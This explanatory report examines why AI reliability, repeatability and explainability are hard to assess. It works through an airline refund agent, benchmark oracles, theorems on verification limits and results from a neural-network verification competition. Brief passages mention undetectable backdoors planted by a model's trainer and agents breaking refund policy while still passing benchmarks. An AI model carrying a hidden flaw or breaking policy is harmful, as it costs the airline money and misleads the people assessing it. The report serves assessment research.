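# Why AI explainability, reliability and repeatability are hard to assess, and the state of research on them

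## What the three properties mean and what it takes to assess them

Buyers, regulators and users look for explainability, reliability and repeatability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they depend on it. An explainable system lets people find out why it produced a particular output, a reliable one does what people require of it, and a repeatable one gives the same result when someone runs it again in the same way. Engineers have long assessed ordinary software for all three by writing specifications, running tests, reading the code and keeping records of failures. Most of that practice relies on a person having written down what the program should do at each point, but the AI systems now in wide use were not made that way.

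### Written programs and trained networks

A programmer who automates airline refunds might write a line of code that allows a refund if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago. Anyone who doubts the program can find that line and work out what will happen at 23 hours and at 25. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, has no such line. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on millions to trillions of numbers called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs score well on a large set of examples.

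Giray's (2020) review of 141 studies, *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, contrasts traditional software with machine learning by what goes into the computer. In traditional software, a person supplies the program and an input, and the computer returns an output. In machine learning, a person supplies examples, and the computer searches a huge space of candidate programs for one that performs well on them. The result is still a program, and anyone with a copy can read every number in it. But the 24-hour rule isn't written in any of those numbers, so a reviewer can't check it the way they would in ordinary code.

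A language model is a network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random (this step is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token. Even then, two runs can produce different text, partly because the number of other requests the server is handling can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computer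 arithmetic rounds its results, so a different order can change the total slightly, which can change which of two nearly equal tokens scores higher.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or code. The model sends its output to a tool, receives the result as text, and continues from there. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that one flawed step near the start can affect every later step and become visible only at the end.

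### An airline agent that issues refunds

Suppose an airline puts such an agent in charge of cancellations and refunds. Delta Air Lines already has an AI assistant for passengers, according to PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026). Customer satisfaction doesn't measure any of the three properties, though, because passengers can be happy with refunds they weren't entitled to.

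*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a test version of the refund agent in a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this setting suits the study of reliability because the rules are explicit and the typical failures would worry a real airline: giving wrong information, breaking policies, leaving transactions unfinished and misreading requests.

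The agent receives the airline's policy as text. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark with emotional customers, reproduces a version of the policy in full. Any booking can be cancelled within 24 hours of purchase, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business class qualifies, while economy and basic economy qualify only if the customer bought travel insurance and has a health or weather reason. If any part of the trip has already been flown, the agent must hand the case to a human. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

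The system's tools are short Python functions, ordinary code that returns an error if the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile. The cancellation tool has no such check on whether a customer qualifies. If the agent calls it for a customer who does not, it cancels the booking anyway, and the policy text includes a warning about this. Enforcing the cancellation rules, which protect the airline's money, therefore depends entirely on how a trained network responds to the policy text.

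### Definitions, and why the properties come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of tasks. "The agent is 99% reliable" means little until we know which requests the figure covers, from which customers, and over what period.

Fields use the words "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently, which causes confusion. In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same person measures the same thing with the same instrument under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when the laboratory changes. Many computer scientists call a result reproducible if the original data and code yield the same numbers again, and replicable if a study with new data confirms it; some fields swap these two terms. The measurement definitions work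 well for AI systems. Repeatability is then how closely results agree when the same system runs again on the same input under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when other people, hardware or software repeat the work. Assessing either one requires choosing which aspects of the results must agree. For example, two runs of the refund agent may refund the same amount to the same credit card but have almost no sentences in common, so they agree if the outcome is compared but not if the text is.

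An explanation is a human-readable account of why a system produced an output. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output. Suppose the agent refuses a refund and cites the 24-hour rule, but would have refunded a politer customer with the same booking. The explanation sounds right because it is clear and quotes a real rule, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the effect of politeness on the decision.

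None of these properties guarantees another. An agent that refunds every basic economy ticket on request is perfectly repeatable and wrong. An agent could also handle ten million requests without a mistake while nobody has any account of how it does so. (Whether people need an explanation before relying on such a record is a separate question.)

Reliability and repeatability are easy to confuse, but two agents that each get 70% of requests right can differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose one agent always succeeds on seven kinds of request out of ten and always fails on the other three, while an erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the kind of request. If each request is put to each agent eight times, the consistent agent gets all eight right for 70% of requests, and the erratic one does so for 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The airline could make good use of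 the consistent agent by sending the three kinds of request it fails on to human staff. This wouldn't work with the erratic agent, because its failures aren't confined to particular kinds of request.

### Four requirements for the refund agent

A requirement is a stated condition a system must meet, precise enough that a test or a proof could show that the system violates it. "The agent should treat customers fairly" is too vague to be a requirement. The thresholds in the requirements below are only illustrations, and an airline would set its own.

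| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reliability | In each calendar month, for at least 999 of every 1,000 cancellation requests, the agent pays a refund exactly when the policy allows one, and in the right amount. |
| Fairness | Between groups of customers whose cases match on every fact the policy makes relevant, the share receiving a refund differs by no more than one percentage point. |
| Explainability | With each refusal the agent names the rule and the booking facts behind it. If a tester changes those facts so that the policy allows a refund, the agent pays it. |
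| Security | No message from a customer, and no other text the agent reads, leads it to pay a forbidden refund or reveal another customer's booking. |

These requirements call for different kinds of evidence. The reliability and fairness requirements concern rates, so an assessor can estimate them from a sample. The security requirement covers every possible message, so a tester cannot establish that the system meets it, however many tricks fail, and one successful trick shows that it does not. To check the explainability requirement, a tester has to alter records and run the case again, because reading the explanation cannot show whether the stated facts affected the result.

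The fairness row also depends on a decision about what counts as unfair. The airline's policy offers goodwill certificates worth $100 per passenger after a cancelled flight, but only to certain customers, and only if they complain and explicitly ask for compensation. An agent that follows the policy exactly can therefore give one eligible family of four $400 and another on the same flight nothing, because only the first complained and asked. Whether that is unfair depends on whether speaking up counts as a relevant fact, which the airline or its regulator has to decide because testing cannot settle it.

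### What an assessment needs

To find out whether a system meets a requirement, an assessor needs a specification, a way to tell a right output from a wrong one, a sample of the conditions of use, and access to the system.

A specification is the requirement in exact, usually mathematical, form. Learned models commonly lack one. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) attributes this to training from data without stating in advance which inputs the model must handle, and to the variety of inputs and outputs, which makes the desired behaviour hard to define. The refund agent's written policy gives it an advantage over most models, but only part of that policy, such as the 24-hour rule, can be stated exactly. It is much harder to define exactly when a customer has "complained".

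An experiment by Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gives an idea of how much exact rules can help. They turned the airline policy into a coded gate that blocks forbidden actions. Average success on the airline tasks rose from 39% to 54% for an agent with 235 billion parameters. The gate made no difference for a 35-billion-parameter agent that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise a cue in free text before acting, the smaller agent scored lower with an enforced coded judgement than with no help. Code therefore helps when the rule can be checked against the records and the agent often breaks it. Even with the gate, the larger agent failed nearly half of its tasks, so most of its failures had causes the gate could not address.

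Assessing a system also requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which software testers call a test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) points out that a test is only as good as its oracle. Good oracles often take a lot of work to provide. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that sometimes nobody can check an answer without redoing the task, whether by hand or by careful reading. Giray cites a 2007 paper that classed machine-learning systems as "non-testable", a label that stems from the lack of a reliable oracle. The problem also concerned working engineers by 2019, when Ishikawa and Yoshioka surveyed 278 people with practical experience of such systems about the difficulties they saw as essential and the causes of those difficulties. Conversational agents are even harder to assess because, as Huo and colleagues note, the same query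 can have several equally acceptable answers.

Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by writing each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes together permit only one final state of the database. A program compares that state with the agent's result and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. This method is fast and requires no subjective judgement, but they acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy by acting without the customer's explicit agreement. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses a later version of the airline tasks, uses a language model to assess policy compliance separately but gives that assessment zero weight in the score, so an agent that breaks the policy can still get a perfect score.

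An oracle is also software and can have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined a fault in τ-bench's scoring function, which resets the database to work out the correct final state and then leaves that state in place. Any program that scores the session afterwards therefore compares the correct state with itself. Chen's own scoring program had recorded 4,194 database passes over 4,320 sessions, but replaying the agents' actions on a clean database gave 2,883. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. The benchmark's built-in score avoids this fault because it records the agent's result before the reset, but anyone who adds their own scoring to someone else's test risks a similar error.

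Even a perfect oracle checks only the cases that are tested. The original airline test has 50 tasks, with simulated customers who mostly follow their instructions. Real passengers may also be frightened, furious or grieving. When *τ-Emotion-Bench* introduced emotional customers, performance dropped substantially, and even the stronger models still commonly violated policy in the airline, telecom and telehealth settings. Testers of conventional software can at least measure how many of the program's statements their tests have run. That measure is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly any input runs the same code and only the computed values differ. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. They also cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7–8% of tests deal with matters such as security, privacy, performance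 and policy compliance.

Finally, testers differ in how much of the system they can access. An outsider may see only the agent's replies. The airline can also log every tool call, which matters because many failures show up only in the record of steps. But if it rents the model from a vendor, it may be unable to inspect the parameters or keep the version it tested. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that whether a tester can read the original reasoning text depends on the model and how the company has deployed it. To assess the explainability requirement in the table, testers also need a copy of the system on which they can change a booking and rerun the case.

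Researchers have used several methods to address these gaps. Mathematicians have proved limits on what any assessor could establish, and computer scientists have proved that particular networks meet exact specifications. Where a proof isn't feasible, statisticians can calculate how many trials it takes to show that failures are rare. Experimenters repeatedly run a model on the same input, or give an agent the same task, and count how often the results agree. Others recheck published benchmark scores. Research on explanations is split between experiments that test whether an explanation matches what happened inside the model and studies of the people who use explanations. Outside auditors and records of deployed systems provide evidence of how systems behave with real users, which laboratory tests leave out.

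## Mathematical limits on what can be established

Mathematicians have proved theorems showing that several kinds of assessment are impossible, regardless of time or skill. Each theorem depends on assumptions that people often leave out when they quote the conclusion. An airline told that nobody can verify an AI system should therefore find out which systems the theorem covers and what kind of verification it rules out.

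### Programs that no procedure can judge

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure can exist.

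Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and it must depend only on the program's behaviour, regardless of how the code is written. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, for example "never issues a forbidden refund". Given any program M, one can write a new program that runs M internally and then issues a forbidden refund if M stops. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so a procedure that recognised rule-breaking in every program could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

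Even short, readable code can be impossible to judge at present. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, states that no such number exists, so certifying the program as safe would mean proving the conjecture.

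Pérez-Acle's own theorem concerns a weaker requirement than Rice's. An AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper may leave some programs undecided, but each approval must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Even so, no fixed rulebook for certificates can cover every safe program. Given a rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A certificate for this program would make the program unsafe, so none can exist under this rulebook. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. This program is only a fixed amount longer than the code that checks certificates.

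For prohibitions, a rulebook can cover every unsafe program, because a record of the run up to the forbidden action proves that the program is unsafe, but it cannot cover every safe one. Pérez-Acle defines confidentiality as publishing the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives. Evidence falls short of both proving and disproving this property, since two outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and an output that seems to be missing may only be late. The same holds for a requirement that the program eventually answer every request.

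These theorems assume that programs have no time limit. If programs are limited to *T* steps, the gatekeeper can find out whether one is unsafe by running it in isolation for *T* steps. A checker that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts before the time is up. Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs the analysis could classify, tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe one. This is weak evidence about the programs a capable agent would write, which are longer and far from random.

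The best response to these limits is to stop requiring a correct verdict on every program. A gatekeeper can reject every program that isn't in an easily checked form, even though some of those programs are safe. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. An airline can also block forbidden actions when the agent attempts them, as Zhang and colleagues' coded gate did, without having to predict them.

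*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which an AI system complied with a policy, which is broader than its proof supports. Hasan encodes the input, output and policy of a single interaction as a string *x*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a long string of random digits has high complexity. The theorem is that, once *n* is large enough, a sound proof system can't prove the combined statement "*x* complies with the policy, and *x* has complexity above *n*". If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print its *x*. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of *n*, so it would be far shorter than *n*, which contradicts the claim that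 *x* has complexity above *n*.

This proof works, but the obstacle comes entirely from the second half of the combined statement, the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974, without any reference to policies, that a proof system can't establish that particular strings have complexity above some threshold. It doesn't follow that compliance on its own is unprovable. Under a policy that only requires an interaction's binary string to end in 0, half of all strings of any given length comply. This satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and some of these strings have very high complexity, yet anyone can certify each one by looking at its last digit. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each interaction, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant interactions would have no such proof within the chosen proof system.

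### Networks that are finite but too large to check exhaustively

Unlike an arbitrary program, a neural network always stops after a fixed number of arithmetic steps, and its inputs are numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. In principle someone could run it on every possible input, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) used this exhaustive method on simple mathematical functions, checking all 2³² values (about 4.3 billion) of a 32-bit input. But a network with five such inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, and checking a trillion per second would take more than 10²⁸ years. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token messages.

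Mathematical shortcuts can avoid running every input, so the difficulty of checking a network depends on how long the best shortcut takes. Much of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to determine whether such a network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits.

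NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". Here the proof is an input, and running the network checks it. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it, and this open question is known as P versus NP.

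The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called SAT ReLU that uses this translation to test verification software for bugs. The benchmark has 50 formulas with a satisfying assignment and 50 without, so the organisers know every correct answer in advance.

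For the formula "(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *c*)", the network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − *s*), where *s* is the number of true terms in the clause. The unit gives 1 if every term is false and 0 otherwise. The network's first output, *y*₁, is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. If *a* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0, both clauses are true and *y*₁ = 1. If *a* = *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, every term in the first clause is false, so *y*₁ = 0.

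If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and *y*₁ is 1 for any 3-SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one, so fractional inputs have to be excluded. The network therefore has a second output, *y*₂, which adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the inputs *x*. That expression is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring *y*₂ ≤ 0 excludes fractions. Each variable needs two more hidden units, one that passes *x* through and one that computes ReLU(2*x* − 1). With *v* variables and *c* clauses, the network has *v* inputs and *c* + 2*v* hidden units, or 3 and 8 in the example. Proving that the network never gives *y*₁ ≥ 1 together with *y*₂ ≤ 0 proves that no assignment satisfies the formula.

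Katz and colleagues used a different expression to exclude fractions, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that it does not exclude them, because every number between 0 and 1 passes its test. Replacing it with *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) corrects the error, and the theorem still holds.

Small networks can be hard to verify too. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make verification hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) represents the true/false values of a formula's variables as the base-4 digits of a single number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so a network with one input can encode a formula of any size.

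*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds random noise to every weight to examine whether hard cases depend on a delicate balance between weights that training would never produce. The construction uses logical formulas of two types, those with an assignment that satisfies every clause and those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The network's highest output differs between the two types by at least a thirtieth of the number of clauses, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 almost never closes that gap. An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely to exist.

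Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the other proofs don't show it either, because each uses a network built to match a formula rather than one trained on data. Verification software does settle many questions about small trained networks. Engineers can also choose designs that are easier to check. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), checking a network without nonlinear units such as ReLUs reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly, but such a network can represent only linear relationships. Ladner and colleagues include a set of less restricted networks, called "two-level lattice" networks, which arrange ReLUs in a way that allows fast verification.

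However, a buyer can't always assume that a network is free of deliberate flaws. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no efficient test will detect.

### A hypothesis refuted in October 2026

NP-completeness alone doesn't establish how long verification must take. To estimate that, researchers often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables.

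*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm for verifying ReLU networks can do much better in the worst case than going through a network's linear regions one at a time. These are regions of the input space within which the output is a linear function of the inputs. If the network has *d* inputs, *h* hidden layers and up to *n* units per layer, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to *n* raised to the power *hd*. A set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, for which the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. If the hypothesis is true, then for a fixed number of layers, the exponent in any algorithm's worst-case running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

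AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, less than two months after the latest version of that paper. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that, as a fraction of *n*, approaches zero as *n* grows. Anthropic also formalised the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that conclusions drawn from the hypothesis may still be true. One such conclusion, that region-by-region search is close to the best possible, has lost its supporting argument but has not been disproved.

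The refutation does not affect other hardness results. The proof by Katz and colleagues never used the hypothesis, and 3-SAT remains NP-complete. Froese and colleagues also proved NP-hardness without it. Under a separate, weaker assumption, which the refutation leaves open, they showed that the exponent on the network's size in any verification algorithm's running time must depend on the number of inputs.

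The refutation doesn't give engineers a faster verifier either. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm doesn't speed up other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic probably does too. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

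### Attributions that fit two opposite models

Explanations have their own limit, which concerns information more than computing time. Feature attribution, a popular type of explanation, gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

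For example, suppose a model scores refund requests using only the number of hours since booking. Its average score is 0.5, and it gives 0.7 to a request made after 10 hours. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The model might give 0.6 at 9 hours and 0.8 at 11, so that waiting helps the customer. A second model might match the first except that it gives 0.8 at 9 hours and 0.6 at 11, so that waiting hurts. If requests at 9 and 11 hours are equally common, both models have the same average and the attribution is +0.2 for both, so a customer can't tell from the attribution whether waiting another hour would help.

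The argument extends to models with many inputs because, under linearity, the attribution for a sum of one-input models must equal the sum of their separate attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues concluded that, for any sufficiently flexible class of models, inferring such behaviour from a complete and linear attribution can be no better than random guessing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. But the argument above applies only to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The paper also describes the difficulty as a lack of identifiability, meaning that the available observations fit several incompatible explanations.

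More observations can solve the problem once the question is specific. To find out whether waiting helps, a tester can run the model at 9 and 11 hours and compare the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs like these, and the explainability requirement for the refund agent already includes such a test. Restricting the model also helps. If the score is known to be a straight-line function of hours, the attribution and the distance from the average number of hours determine its slope, so the two opposite models can't both fit the attribution.

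### Fairness criteria that conflict

The last of these limits would remain even if assessors could verify and explain everything about a system, because it concerns requirements that contradict one another. Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), proved that three error rates can't in general all be equal between two groups. Suppose the airline uses a model to flag refund claims that may be fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent, and the miss rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the model fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags. For a group in which a fraction *p* of claims is fraudulent, the three are linked by simple counting:

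false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false accusations or catches no fraud. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups with fraud rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
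| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An honest customer in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. If the airline achieved a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups without missing more fraud, it would flag only 25 honest claims in group A, and precision there would rise to 400 out of 425, or 94%. A flag would then be stronger evidence of fraud in group A than in group B.

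Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), reached a similar conclusion for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They required the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of claims with a score of 0.3 are fraudulent. They also required fraudulent claims to have the same average score, *f*, in both groups, and honest claims to have the same average score, *g*. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its fraud rate, *p*, so *p* = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*, or *p*(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*)*g*. If the fraud rates differ, the same *f* and *g* can satisfy this equation for both groups only if *f* = 1 and *g* = 0, which means perfect prediction.

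Under both theorems, the conflict therefore disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The airline can't rely on either condition for fraud, so it or its regulator has to decide which inequality matters more and write that choice into the requirement. Refund eligibility is different because the policy and the booking record already determine most of the answers. An agent that applied the rules correctly in those cases would make no errors in either group, so the conflict wouldn't arise. An airline can avoid part of the problem by using predictions only when recorded facts aren't enough to make a decision.

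## Proofs about particular networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Despite the hardness theorems, software can often prove or disprove that a particular network has a given property. A proof covers even inputs that testers would not have thought to try.

### How a verifier works

A verification question is whether a network's output has a given property for every input in a given region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output lacks the property. Finding a counterexample or proving that none exists settles the question.

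For example, suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The property to prove is that *y* is never negative.

Verifiers begin with bound propagation, which calculates limits on the values in each layer from the limits on the layer before. The simplest version uses intervals. Here *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest possible second term from the smallest possible first term gives 0 − 1, so *y* is at least −1. This bound is true but too low to prove the property, because it combines values that can't occur together. The first term is 0 only if both inputs are 0, while the second is 1 only if *x*₁ is 1.

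Linear bounds avoid some of this waste by expressing each limit in terms of the original inputs. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Putting *x*₁ − *x*₂ in place of *z* gives

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = *x*₁/2 + 3*x*₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is never below −1/2, which is closer to the truth but still not enough.

Branch and bound finishes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the second ReLU outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which can't be negative. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second ReLU passes its input through, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which can't be negative either. Every input in the region falls under one of these cases, so the property holds.

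Only one ReLU needed splitting, because the input to the other is never negative. A network with *k* undecided units, whose inputs could have either sign, can need up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because they recalculate the bounds in each case and stop splitting wherever the bounds already prove the property. A tool that only calculates bounds is quick but sometimes returns "unknown". Branch and bound eventually gives a definite answer for a ReLU network, but it can take too long to be practical.

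Small losses of precision can grow quickly with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks between two graphics processors in a way that forced them to replace some linear bounds with intervals. The final bounds hardly changed for their shallowest networks but were off by as much as 5.6 for deeper ones and by almost 800 for the deepest.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner and colleagues ran the 2026 entries on rented machines of equal cost. Each task had a network, a property to check and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark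 so that the best tool scored 100.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400 on the main track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 tasks. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote most of the code. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

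These totals don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a network from outside the competition. Entrants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative, and the table shows some of α,β-CROWN's.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
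| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

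The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the lattice networks are huge, but they have only two inputs and a structure that suits verification. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller than VGG16, yet no tool proved any property of them. They round many internal values to plus or minus 1, which creates abrupt jumps.

The 18 properties tested on VGG16 are narrow. Each is a claim that small changes to one particular photograph cannot make the network misclassify it, so a proof doesn't cover unrelated photographs. Some properties allow changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

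The vision transformers are more relevant to language models, which are usually transformers too. The benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers and other components to make verification feasible, and the reduced networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The larger agent in Zhang and colleagues' airline experiment had about three million times as many parameters as these networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties. The designers warn that this benchmark may fail to expose false proofs, because they removed the cases in which they could easily find a counterexample. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its extra 77 proofs need confirmation.

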